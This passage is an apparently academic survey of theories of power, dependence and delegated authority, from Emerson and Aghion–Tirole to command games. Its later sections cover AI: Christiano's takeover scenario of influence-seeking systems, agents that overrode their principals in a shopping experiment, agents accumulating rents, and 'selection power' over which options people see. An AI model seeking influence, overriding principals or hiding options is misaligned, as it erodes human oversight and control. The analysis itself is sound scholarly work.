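Abizadeh's later article answers Barry and Dowding with the case of an old, bedridden mafia boss who can no longer punish anyone. His gang has wiped out its rivals, so his men have little to fear from outside either. But they are so used to anticipating his wishes that they can't imagine living any other way, and they carry out whatever they think he wants. In Barry's terms he is lucky, since he gets his way without trying. Abizadeh thinks he plainly has power, because what happens depends on what he wants.

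For Abizadeh, an actor has power only if the outcome would change with the actor's wishes, which separates power from mere benefit. If your neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you benefit, but they would have splashed it whatever you wanted. A reliable supply of clean water is a lasting benefit of the same kind, since the pipes would not start to carry kombucha if you came to prefer it.

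The distinction improves on Barry's, which counts the boss and the gardener as lucky in the same sense. Republicans may dislike its implication that a slave whose master grants every request has power, since the results follow the slave's wishes. Pettit would still call the slave unfree. Both descriptions can be correct, because the slave has power for now but no protection against losing it.

### Whose preferences may count

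Economists who try to measure power also disagree about what to hold fixed. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study decision rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. They measure a person's influence by her menu, the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stayed the same. In a five-member committee, a member's menu contains both yes and no if the other four split two to two. If they split three to one, it contains only the result the three want. When each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly in 6 of the 16 possible cases, so the member is decisive 37.5% of the time.

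Two other theorists, Braham and Holler, had objected to an earlier measure that took account of preferences. They argued that power is an ability, so it must follow from the rules of the game, whatever the players want. Basteck and Lojkine answer that an actor's power may depend on other people's preferences, but not on her own. If it depended on her own, she could become powerful just by learning to want what was going to happen anyway. Varying her preferences rules this out. Other people's preferences matter because they limit what she can achieve. For example, a member whose four colleagues always vote together has the same formal vote as each of them but never decides anything.

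This view is an alternative to Dowding's definition, which keeps an actor's power constant when other people's preferences change. Basteck and Lojkine's framework covers formal rules, not unofficial advisers, but the same reasoning applies to them. If the member would follow any recommendation the adviser made, the adviser has the member's whole menu, but if she follows only recommendations she already agrees with, the adviser's menu has one item.

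Basteck and Lojkine also prove a result that connects influence with standing. Suppose any outcome could be a person's favourite. Then one rule leaves her at least as well off as another, whatever she and everyone else want, exactly when her menu under the first always includes everything in her menu under the second. A voter who happens to agree with the majority can do well without any influence. The strict view is still right to this extent, since such luck is no substitute for influence if she cares about doing well after other people change their minds.

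Abizadeh's test and the menu test give different results for one of his own examples. A government keeps corporate taxes low because hundreds of small business owners would otherwise move away. One owner has to stay for family reasons, but he enjoys the low taxes too. Abizadeh says that this owner has power, because if small business owners came to want higher taxes to pay for a skilled workforce, the government would raise them. But the government is responding to the other owners' wishes. If the immobile owner alone changed his mind, taxes would stay where they were, so his menu has one item. Nothing would change either if the government stopped responding to him in particular, so he has no borrowed power. The title of Dowding's later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, describes this owner well.

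### Degrees of robustness

Power can survive some refusals and not others, so robustness to refusal is a matter of degree. Guaranteed value measures only the extreme case, in which everyone turns against the actor at once. Suppose an adviser's only listener refuses one time in ten. The adviser then fails one time in ten. Now suppose a ruler has 100 guards, any 60 of whom can hold the palace, and each guard also refuses one time in ten. If the guards decide independently, about ten will typically refuse. The ruler would lose the palace only if at least 41 refused, which will practically never happen. The adviser and the ruler both depend completely on other people, and neither can guarantee anything, but the ruler's power is far more robust.

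Hume's point about presumed opinion complicates the comparison. Guards who obey partly because they expect others to obey do not decide independently, so a rumour that 30 are about to desert may persuade another 30 to join them. The ruler is then safe from scattered refusals but not from a coordinated one, and years of perfect obedience may be poor evidence of how close the guards are to mutiny.

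How much robustness matters depends on why one wants to know who has power. Abizadeh reports that Morriss gave the concept of power three purposes: finding out how to get things done, deciding whom to hold responsible, and judging social arrangements. A lobbyist who wants a road next month should talk to the ruler's favourite adviser, even if the ruler may dismiss the adviser next year. Someone judging whether the adviser's position is secure needs to know how easily the ruler could dismiss the adviser.

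How secure someone's power is depends on how much others would lose by refusing, as well as on how many would have to refuse. In the game with one adviser, a decider who ignores honest advice loses 1. If a second, equally good adviser were available, the decider could ignore the first and lose nothing. The first adviser's power would then be much less secure, even though their abilities would be the same.

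## The view that power is the other side of dependence

A second good adviser reduces the first one's power because the decider no longer needs the first as much. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on this need. On his view, a decider may be free to refuse an adviser, but she then loses whatever the adviser was providing. The adviser has power over her to the extent that she cannot do without it.

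### Emerson's equation

Emerson writes the theory as P_ab = D_ba, meaning A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A person who needs a loan to build a house depends more on a lender if she badly wants the house, and less if there are many other lenders. Switching can also be difficult or expensive, which makes a lender in a distant city a poor alternative. Emerson specifies only the direction of these effects and leaves the exact formula to experiment.

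Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power is a potential that becomes visible only when A asks B to do something B does not want to do. It can also extend beyond the matter on which B depends. He notes that if B needs A's love and respect, A might draw B into crime.

The game with one adviser and one decider shows roughly how large this power is. The decider got 2 from following honest advice and 1 from ignoring the adviser. If the adviser would help only in return for a favour, the decider should be willing to grant any favour that reduced her payoff by less than 1. If a second, equally good adviser asked for nothing, she should grant the first no favour. Harsanyi's "strength" of power, what B would lose by refusing, is nearly the same quantity. Emerson also explains where the loss comes from.

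Dependence usually runs both ways, so a matching equation gives B's power over A. Emerson defines A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. When the two depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. Emerson compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the students who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relationships might be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb each had far more control over the other than a casual friend has.

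An adviser can therefore have considerable borrowed power and still be the weaker party. An adviser who has strong opinions but no vote, and only one voting member who listens, needs that member badly. If the member has other advisers, she can demand flattery or favours in return for her attention, even while she follows this one's advice on most votes.

### Four ways of restoring balance

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker party a reason to change something. One possible reaction is to mind the demands less, which leaves the inequality as it was. Emerson thought this happens when members of low castes learn to submit without pain. It makes the present demand easier to bear but doesn't protect the weaker party against the next one.

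Two factors determine how much each party depends on the other, so exactly four changes can narrow the gap in dependence. The table shows these changes for a committee member who depends heavily on an adviser.

| Change | Emerson's name for the process | What the member could do |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker party wants less | Withdrawal | Stop caring about the technical questions |
| The weaker party finds alternatives | Extension of the network | Consult a second adviser |
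| The stronger party wants more | Giving status | Offer a title that the adviser would hate to lose |
| The stronger party loses alternatives | Coalition | Agree with the other members to deal with the adviser only as a group |

Emerson illustrates most of this with an example about children. A and B are each other's only playmates and take turns deciding what to play. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before, so Emerson expects A slowly to dominate. B may lose interest in playing, or may make friends with C, which gives every child two playmates and restores the balance.

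If B and C instead unite and deal with A as one, they have formed a coalition. Emerson distinguishes this from friendship between B and C, which reduces A's power by giving each of them an alternative to A. A coalition increases their own power by leaving A with no alternative to them. Emerson reads Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for such a coalition.

Less obviously, a group can make its most valued members more dependent on it by giving them status. These members are often welcome in other groups, so they need this one least and are the most likely to leave. In Emerson's made-up figures for a group of five, the group's dependence on its most valued member is 5 and that member's dependence on the group is 1. Prestige is easy for the group to give, and it gives the member more to lose by leaving. In the example, it raises the member's dependence to 5. A ruler who gives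 an indispensable adviser a grand title may therefore be making the adviser more dependent on the ruler.

In Emerson's account, official authority comes from a coalition. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty back the demand. If the dean ordered the same professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. The dean borrows power from the faculty, who lend it only for certain purposes.

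The theory has trouble with influence that its target doesn't notice. In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin imagines that A secretly controls the temperature in B's room and gets B to take off a sweater. By Dahl's definition A has power over B, but most people would hesitate to call this an exchange. A defender of Emerson could answer that B depends on A for comfort. But B doesn't know this and has no reason to look for another room, so none of the four changes is likely to begin. Hidden power may therefore last longer than open power.

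Baldwin also criticises the idea that power means getting people to act "against their will". He writes that few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse to do it for a million dollars an hour. Whether someone is willing depends on what they would lose by refusing, and power often works by changing that. This is a problem for the strict view, which treats a person's will as fixed and power as overcoming it.

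### Bargaining experiments

Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook tested these ideas in the laboratory. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews this research. In the 1978 experiment, Cook and Emerson gave every participant the same number of possible partners. All deals were worth the same in the balanced networks, but in the unbalanced ones, a deal with the person in the central position was worth more than a deal between two others.

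A made-up case shows how dependence can give one person power. Four people can each make one deal per round. If every pair has 20 points to divide, everyone has equally good alternatives and an even split is likely. Now suppose that deals with one central person are still worth 20, but deals among the other three are worth only 10. Two of those three who deal with each other will get about 5 each, so none of them has to accept less than 5 from the central person. But anyone who holds out for much more will lose the deal to somebody else, so the central person should end up with about 15.

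Cook and Emerson found the pattern the theory predicts. The gap between the central person and the others became very small in balanced networks and persisted in unbalanced ones. Since everyone had the same number of partners, the quality of their alternatives, rather than the number, can explain the difference.

In 1983 Cook, Emerson and two colleagues developed what became the standard design for such experiments, using a network of five positions. They assigned people to positions at random and kept them there. Partners exchanged offers and counter-offers over a fixed number of points until they agreed or ran out of time, and pairs that failed to agree got nothing. The researchers also restricted what participants knew, so that a sense of fairness would affect the bargaining less.

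Cook and Yamagishi later derived exact predictions from the theory by assuming that bargaining stops when both partners are equally dependent on each other. Suppose A and B have 20 points to divide, and A has an alternative deal worth 8 points while B has one worth nothing. Under this assumption, A gets 14 and B gets 6, because each would then lose 6 points if the deal fell through.

The theory predicts that even a person with two possible partners can have little power. Suppose five people are in a line, A–B–C–D–E, and each can make one deal per round with a neighbour. C, in the middle, can deal with B or D. But B can always turn to A, who has no other partner and will accept almost anything, and D can turn to E in the same way. To get a deal, C has to offer terms about as good as those that A and E offer, so B and D should get nearly all the gains. A courtier who knows two ministers may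 be in a similar position if each minister has a crowd of petitioners.

Later experiments support the general idea better than the exact predictions. Yamagishi and Cook found in 1993 that people in strong positions earned more. Cook and Gillmore (1984) let the two weaker members of a three-person network join forces against the third. The pair often did, especially when the imbalance was large, and the coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. But when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, Cook and Yamagishi's came ninth. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the best theory took account of how likely each person was to be left without a deal.

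These experiments also used binding agreements, whereas much advice is closer to a favour that may or may not be returned. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares the two in an experiment. The prediction was that people use their power less when they exchange favours without knowing what they will get in return, but the results only partly supported the specific predictions. An adviser who could drive a hard bargain may therefore not do so.

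### Formal and real authority

An adviser usually controls information. Aghion and Tirole modelled dependence on it in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They begin by observing that people with formal authority, the right to decide, often lack real authority. Shareholders have rights over a company's board, but the board may do what the top executives want, and the executives may approve whatever their divisions propose.

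The model has a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent, who makes recommendations. There are at least three possible projects, which look alike at first. For each party, at least one is so bad that choosing without information isn't worth the risk. Both parties investigate, and the principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the agent has probability e.

If the principal is informed, she chooses the project she likes best and does not need the agent. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it because it is good for her on average and any other choice would be a guess. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's real authority is the probability that he is informed and she is not, (1 − E)e. All of it is borrowed, since she can overrule him whenever she likes. Her own investigation, like other partners in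 Emerson's theory, gives her another way to get what the agent offers.

The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's is worth b to him. On average, the agent's favourite gives the principal αB, and the principal's favourite gives the agent βb. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely their interests agree. With gₚ and gₐ for the costs of investigating, the payoffs are

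uₚ = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

uₐ = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e).

Each party investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth:

(1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E)

(1 − E)b = gₐ′(e).

The left-hand sides give the benefit of extra effort. If the principal becomes informed, she gets B instead of the αeB she could expect from relying on the agent. She therefore investigates less when he is diligent and shares her interests. The agent's knowledge gets him his favourite project only when she is uninformed, so he has less reason to investigate the more she does.

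Suppose the agent's cost is e²/2 and b is 1. The agent's condition becomes e = 1 − E, and his real authority is (1 − E)². If the principal is informed 20% of the time, his real authority is 0.64. If she is informed 60% of the time, it is 0.16. It falls to a quarter because she is uninformed half as often, and he is informed half as often because he expects her to overrule him more often.

### Why a busy principal may gain

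A principal who investigates more gains control but discourages the agent's initiative. Suppose B is 1, α and β are both 0.5, and the principal's cost is cE²/2, where c is higher the busier she is. The two effort conditions then give E = 0.6 when c is 4/3 and E = 0.2 when c is 3.

| | Principal with time (c = 4/3) | Overloaded principal (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal is informed | 0.60 | 0.20 |
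| Chance that the agent is informed | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Agent's real authority | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Chance that nothing is done | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Principal's expected benefit from projects | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Principal's cost of investigating | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Principal's payoff | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Agent's payoff | 0.38 | 0.42 |

An overloaded principal loses control, and the projects are worth less to her. But the agent does more of the work, so in this example she ends up slightly better off. With other numbers she could easily be worse off, and Aghion and Tirole conclude only that the effect can go either way.

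A principal with spare time cannot get the same result by promising to leave the agent alone. If he believed her and was informed 80% of the time, she would find it worth being informed 45% of the time. He would foresee this and work less. Her promise becomes credible if she really is too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, a superior always gains by taking on so many subordinates that one more would reduce profit if their efforts stayed fixed. They remark that playing golf would be more pleasant than overwork, but nobody would believe that she would stay on the course.

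Urgency also increases the agent's authority. In a variant of the model, the principal starts to investigate only after the agent has proposed a product, and she loses a month of sales for every month she investigates. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the sooner she stops checking and approves the proposal. An agent with a self-serving proposal might therefore want to submit it late, though a late proposal may make her suspicious.

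Real authority in this model is not the same as standing. Someone who can trust a well-informed superior may do better with less influence. If β were 0.9, the principal's favourite project would suit the agent almost as well as the agent's own favourite. The agent would get his way four times as often with the overloaded principal as with the one who has time, but his payoff would be 0.50 rather than 0.62.

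When interests diverge, the agent has a reason to keep the principal dependent. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by telling her something that would make her own investigation easier only if β, the degree to which her preferred choice also serves him, is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. With β at 0.5, an agent who is informed 40% of the time would share what he knows, but one who is informed 80% of the time would not. The agent with more real authority therefore has reason to conceal what he knows, much like the minister in Shen Buhai's warning who limits what the ruler sees and hears.

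A principal can also give up the right to decide. She can then no longer overrule the agent when both are informed, so he investigates harder. Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, such as how an employee dresses, and to keep decisions they already understand well from experience. An agent with formal authority no longer depends on the principal's approval, although he still depends on whoever upholds the arrangement.

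### How power is earned and kept

Aghion and Tirole's basic model covers a single decision. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, studied a principal and an agent who meet repeatedly. The agent can always carry out the project he likes best. In some periods the project the principal likes best is also available, but only the agent knows when. The principal has no money to reward him for honesty, so she rewards him with more discretion later.

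Suppose each party gets 3 from its own favourite project, 2 from the other's favourite, and nothing from a safe default. The principal's favourite is available half the time, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the agent always chooses the principal's favourite when it is available and his own when it isn't, both average 2.5 per period. But he would get 3 every period by claiming that her favourite was never available.

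The solution works like a running account of what the principal owes the agent. Suppose the agent expects an average of 2.5 per period. If he chooses his own favourite, he gets 3 now, and his expected average from then on falls to about 2.44. If he chooses the principal's favourite, he gets only 2 now, but his expected average rises to about 2.56. Both choices are worth the same to him in total, so he gains nothing by lying.

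The account cannot rise for ever, because the agent can never get more than 3 per period. In this example, once he expects 2.9, choosing the principal's favourite one more time brings him to 3, and she can keep that promise only by letting him do what he likes from then on. If the account falls far enough, he may instead be permanently limited to her favourite project or the default. Li and colleagues prove that the flexible period always ends and that it can end in either way. For some payoffs, it can also end with the principal choosing the default for ever.

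In the example, the principal earns an average of 2.5 while the relationship is flexible, 2 once the agent has full discretion, and 1.5 if the agent is restricted. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, had found the same decline in a closely related model, where profits fall as the firm's organization becomes more rigid. The principal accepts the decline because the promise of later power made the agent honest earlier.

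How the relationship ends depends on luck. During the flexible period, the agent chooses the principal's favourite option whenever he can. If that option is often available early on, he may gain permanent control. An equally loyal agent with fewer chances to choose it may end up with hardly any discretion. Two firms that start out identical can therefore develop different structures and lasting differences in performance.

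The agent's control also lasts even though the principal never gives up her formal authority. If she insisted on the default, she would get 0 instead of 2. If she chose some other project, both parties could respond by withholding the effort it requires, and she would again get 0. The agent's guaranteed value is zero throughout, even while he receives the highest payoff the game allows. On the strict view he would have no power, which is hard to accept when he gets his way in every period and the principal would lose by stopping him. Still, withholding effort would hurt the agent too, and a principal who doubted that he would do it might test him.

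Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017) applies the model to the American retailer Sears. The mail-order catalogue had once brought in a large part of Sears's revenue, and the company gave the catalogue division more power year after year. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, and analysts had long urged Sears to concentrate on its shops, but the leadership could not overrule the division. According to Powell, a manager who breaks such a promise leaves the employee with no reason to care about the firm's welfare, or even to stay. The case fits the model but does not test it, since misjudgement or attachment to a famous product could have had the same result.

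Promises of this kind matter most where no court will enforce an agreement. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, study organizations that govern themselves and so cannot rely on outsiders to enforce contracts. In Li and colleagues' model, the agent's control grows only because of what the principal owes him. The model leaves out the possibility that following advice makes a decision-maker more dependent on it.

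### Whether AI agents would collect large rents

An agent that is hard to monitor may be able to keep some of the value of the work, for example by billing eight hours for a six-hour job. Economists call such gains agency rents. If AI agents collected large rents and could save them, they might turn influence that depends on their users into resources that do not.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which something like this ends in catastrophe. AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, while what people really wanted gets lost. Advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money has done some good. Systems that seek influence tend to gain it, until people can no longer recover control.

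In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that research on principals and agents does not support this fear. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that a more capable agent keeps more but the principal gets more too. The research has found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but it has not found that intelligence is one of them. Most of the models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom would be worse off if the candidates were cleverer.

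Hanson is right that an agent's cleverness alone need not hurt the principal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who finds it easier to investigate can benefit a principal whose interests he shares. But models with perfectly rational agents usually also have perfectly rational principals, who know what the agent might do. These models show little about what happens when the agent understands much more than the principal and can do things she has never thought of. The example of the child monarch also shows little, because a clever regent might serve the child well or take the throne.

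Hanson's list of difficulties also has mixed implications for AI. He notes that unusual agents are harder to manage because they are harder to replace. Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, so users may have many similar agents to choose from, which should keep rents low. Emerson's account implies that this competition would reduce each agent's power. But copies of one system might also coordinate easily, and the user would then face something closer to a coalition than a market.

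There is some direct evidence of conflict between AI agents and their principals, but it does not show how large the rents would be. A comment on Overcoming Bias summarises *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which Phelps and Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models now far out of date. Agents based on both models overrode their principal's objectives. The summary does not estimate what the agents gained, if anything.

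Christiano's scenario may not need unusually large rents. If AI agents did a large share of the world's work and each kept a modest rent, their combined holdings could become very large over time. Hanson himself treats it as a well-known concern that AI systems could save their income and eventually control most capital, though he considers this separate from the claim that people would end up worse off in absolute terms. Ordinary rents could therefore greatly increase the standing of AI agents, provided that the agents, not their owners, kept what they earned.

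### Choosing which options are shown

An agent can also shape a decision by choosing what the decider sees. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) define selection power as the capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the set of possible options, controlling which of them are presented, and framing the reasons for each. They argue that an AI agent with this capacity can determine the outcome even when a person makes the final choice and can veto every action. They think that in many regulated fields where decisions are hard to reverse, selection power often creates more risk than poor reasoning or wrong objectives.

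Suppose a bank officer must choose one of ten lawful ways to restructure a loan, and an AI system shows her only three, with honest reasons for each. If the system leaves out the one she would have preferred, it changes the result without breaking a rule or telling a lie. The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has a similar opportunity, because he decides which of the projects he has investigated to report.

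The omission gives the system power only if the officer would have chosen one of the other seven options and cannot easily list them herself. Her dependence is then harder to notice than that of a borrower with a poor offer, who can see the interest rate and ask another lender for a better one. The officer sees three acceptable options and cannot tell from them that a better one is missing.

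## Measuring borrowed power in a game

In the bank example, the AI system's power depends on how often the officer would otherwise have chosen an option that the system left out. That frequency is a number, so perhaps borrowed power in general can also be expressed as a number, separate from what an actor could do alone. The calculation is easy for a small committee. Several general measures of power in games exist, but their inventors did not design them to separate borrowed power from an actor's own, and the measures treat the same committee quite differently.

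### A vote with one follower

Three members decide yes or no by majority. Members 1 and 3 each vote at random, with equal chances of yes and no. Member 2 copies member 1 with probability q and otherwise votes at random too. A member decides the result if it would have been different had that member wanted the opposite.

When member 2 copies, she and member 1 form a majority, so member 1 always decides. When she doesn't, member 1 decides only if members 2 and 3 split, which happens half the time. Member 1 therefore decides with probability

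q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = (1 + q)/2.

If member 2 stopped responding to member 1 and always voted at random, this would fall to 1/2. So 1/2 is member 1's own power and q/2 is borrowed.

Member 3 decides the result only when member 2 votes independently and disagrees with member 1, which has probability (1 − q)/2. Member 2's own wishes decide it only when she votes independently and the other two split, which also has probability (1 − q)/2. She can restore her probability to 1/2 if she stops copying, but member 3's recovers only if she does so.

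Suppose instead that member 2 follows an adviser who has no vote, again with probability q. The adviser decides the outcome when member 2 follows and members 1 and 3 split, which happens with probability q/2. All of the adviser's power is borrowed. The table gives the figures for q = 0.6.

| Probability of deciding | Nobody follows anyone | Member 2 copies member 1 | Member 2 follows the adviser |
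|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Adviser | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Member 1 and the adviser each borrow 0.3. The adviser's gain comes entirely from member 2, while member 1's comes from both member 2 and member 3, who has no part in the arrangement.

The figures need not add up to a fixed total. After a two-to-one vote, either member of the majority could have changed the result, so both count as deciding it. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a method for scoring authority in systems of AI agents, also lets scores add up to more than one. If either of two agents can carry out an action alone, both score 1. The method records the largest share of authority an agent has in any permitted arrangement, not how often that arrangement occurs. Such a score suits a security check, but it would not distinguish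 a follower who copies every vote from one who copies one vote in a hundred.

How much of member 1's power is his own and how much is borrowed depends on what member 2 would do if she stopped copying him. Suppose she copies member 3 whenever she doesn't copy member 1. Member 1 then decides the outcome with probability q, but he would never decide it if she stopped responding to him, because members 2 and 3 would always outvote him. All of his power is now borrowed, although his vote counts for as much under the rules as before.

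The split is also harder to interpret when there are several followers. If members 2 and 3 both always copy member 1, he decides every vote. If only one of them stops, he still decides every vote with the other's help, so measuring against each follower separately gives him no borrowed power. But if both stop, his probability of deciding falls from 1 to 1/2. Someone with more followers than he needs can therefore depend heavily on them as a group without depending on any one of them.

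### Command games

In most organizations, one person's power over another passes through intermediaries. *On authority distributions in organizations* (Hu and Shapley, 2003) studied such chains by giving each member a "command game", a voting game about what that member does. As restated in *Measuring influence in command games* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2009), a boss set for a member is a group that can make the member act regardless of what the member thinks. An approval set is a group whose consent allows the member to act if the member wants to. A coalition wins the command game if it is a boss set, or if it consists of the member together with a boss set or an approval set.

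The Shapley–Shubik index then measures each player's power in each command game. Players can join a coalition one at a time in many different orders. In each order, one player's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and a player's index is the share of all possible orders in which that player does so. P(j, k) is player k's index in the command game for player j. Row j of the table P shows how much each player controls player j, and its entries add up to 1.

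Hu and Shapley look for a distribution of authority, π, that satisfies

π = πP, or πₖ = Σⱼ πⱼP(j, k) for every player k.

A player's authority is the sum of everyone's authority, weighted by how much the player controls each person. Controlling someone with a lot of authority therefore adds more than controlling someone with little.

Suppose player 2 heads an office in which players 1 and 3 can act only with the head's approval, while the head needs approval from only one of them. In player 1's command game, players 1 and 2 are both necessary, so each completes the coalition in half of the orders in which the three players can join. In the head's game, the head completes the coalition except when joining first, so the head's share of power is 2/3 and the other two players have 1/6 each.

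| Whose actions | Player 1's control | Player 2's control | Player 3's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The equation for player 1 is π₁ = π₁/2 + π₂/6, so π₁ = π₂/3. Likewise, π₃ = π₂/3. Since the three shares sum to 1, π = (1/5, 3/5, 1/5).

The head's 0.6 consists of 0.4 from control over the head's own actions and 0.1 from control over each of the others. The 0.4 also depends on control over the others, so the borrowed part is not just the remaining 0.2. If players 1 and 3 no longer need the head's approval, the equation for the head becomes π₂ = 2π₂/3, which only zero satisfies. The head loses all authority because the head still needs somebody's approval and nobody needs the head's. If the head needs no approval either, every possible distribution satisfies the equation, so it does not determine π for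 people who are independent of each other.

Command games are better at tracing power back to its source. In one of Hu and Shapley's examples, player 1 commands player 2, and either of them can command player 3. Players 1 and 2 have equal power over player 3, but player 2 is only player 1's agent, and player 1 prevails if their orders conflict. The equation accordingly gives all the authority to player 1.

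Grabisch and Rusinowska analyze a Confucian model of society in which a man obeys the king, and a wife and child obey the man. The king "should respect his people", which could mean he needs the approval of all three, two, or just one of them.

| Approvals the king needs | King | Man | Wife | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Two | 6/11 | 3/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| One | 12/17 | 3/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 |

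The man has a third of the authority in the first row even though he has to obey the king. One-ninth comes from the king's need for his approval. The other two-ninths come from the wife and child, who obey the man and whose approval the king also needs. If the king needed nobody's approval, he would have all the authority.

Hu and Shapley allow a player to be an asset or a task, so the three-member committee fits their framework if its decision is treated as a fourth player that obeys any majority. Each member has an index of 1/3 in the decision's command game. If member 2 always copies member 1, member 2's share passes to member 1, who then has 2/3, while member 3 keeps 1/3. But member 1 now decides every vote, and member 3 never does. Hu and Shapley's separate analysis of indirect commands reflects this, because member 1 commands member 2 and together they command the decision.

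Partial copying causes a further problem. If member 2 copies member 1 with probability q, a natural version of her row is (q, 1 − q, 0). At each step, a fraction q of her remaining authority passes to member 1 and none comes back, so in the long run he gets all of it, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99.

Hu and Shapley call π an equilibrium only in the sense that the power flowing into each player equals the power flowing out. Players in a command game have no payoffs and don't choose strategies. Hu and Shapley assume that everyone strictly obeys the rules, but note that real managers may hide information from the owners who supposedly command them.

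### From inclinations to decisions

In Hoede and Bakker's 1982 model, each player starts with an inclination to say yes or no. An influence function turns the players' combined inclinations into individual decisions, which determine the group's decision. Hoede and Bakker's index scores each player's power in this setting, but Grabisch and Rusinowska object that it hides what the influence function does. In the committee, comparing only member 1's inclination with the final result would give a score of (1 + q)/2, without showing that part of it came through member 2.

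Grabisch and Rusinowska therefore measure influence on each person separately. Their index of direct influence is the share of cases in which the target decides as the influencer leans, counting only cases where the two lean opposite ways. The influencer can also be a coalition whose members all lean the same way, and some cases can be given more weight than others. Member 1's index is q for member 2 and zero for member 3. But member 1's borrowed power over the result is only q/2, because changing member 2's vote changes the result only when members 1 and 3 disagree.

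The index can count agreement as influence, which is Dahl's chameleon problem again. In the Confucian model, the wife decides as the man leans, regardless of the king's inclination. When the king leans yes and the wife no, the man leans yes half the time, so the king's index of direct influence on the wife is 1/2. The remedy is to take the share of all cases in which the target decides as the influencer leans and subtract the share in which the target decides the opposite. The difference is zero for the king and the wife, and (1 + q)/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q for members 1 and 2. Grabisch and Rusinowska prove that this difference equals the Banzhaf index, a standard index of voting power, if the target follows the command game and abstains when no united group can command.

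Influence functions can describe behaviour that command games cannot, such as people always doing the opposite of what they are inclined to do. But applying the function once covers only one step of influence. If the king leans yes and the man no, the man decides yes while his wife, following his original inclination, decides no. Grabisch and Rusinowska planned to study repeated applications of the function, which would let the king's influence reach her. Here too, the function fixes the players' responses in advance rather than letting them choose, so the model has no equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense.

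The 2024 theory by De Luca lets influence act on what people want, and makes it weaken along a chain. If player 1 influences player 2 with strength f, player 2 acts on the mixed preference

U₂ = fU₁ + (1 − f)u₂,

where U₁ is what player 1 acts on and u₂ is what player 2 originally wanted. If f is 1/2 and player 2 influences player 3 equally strongly, player 1's wishes make up a quarter of what player 3 acts on. When two players influence each other with strength 1/2, some of each player's influence comes back, so each acts two-thirds on their own wishes and one-third on the other's.

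A small change in influence over a member's wishes can reverse her votes. Suppose members 1 and 2 disagree but care equally about the result. With f = 0.4, member 2 still votes her own way every time, and with f = 0.6 she votes his way every time. Someone who saw only her votes would think he had no influence at 0.4 and complete control at 0.6.

### The best result an actor could get

An actor might care less about deciding the result than about getting what it wants. midco and TurnTrout define a player's POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word, as the best result it could expect, averaged over the goals it might have, while everyone else's strategies stay fixed:

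POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ].

Here tᵢ is player i's goal, aᵢ is an action, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and fᵢ is player i's expected reward. Unlike guaranteed value, POWER does not assume that the other players act to minimize player i's reward.

midco and TurnTrout prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form an equilibrium. The proof is short. The best a player could get is at least as much as its actual strategy gets, and the actual rewards add up to c. The two totals are equal only if everyone is already doing the best they can against the others, as in an equilibrium.

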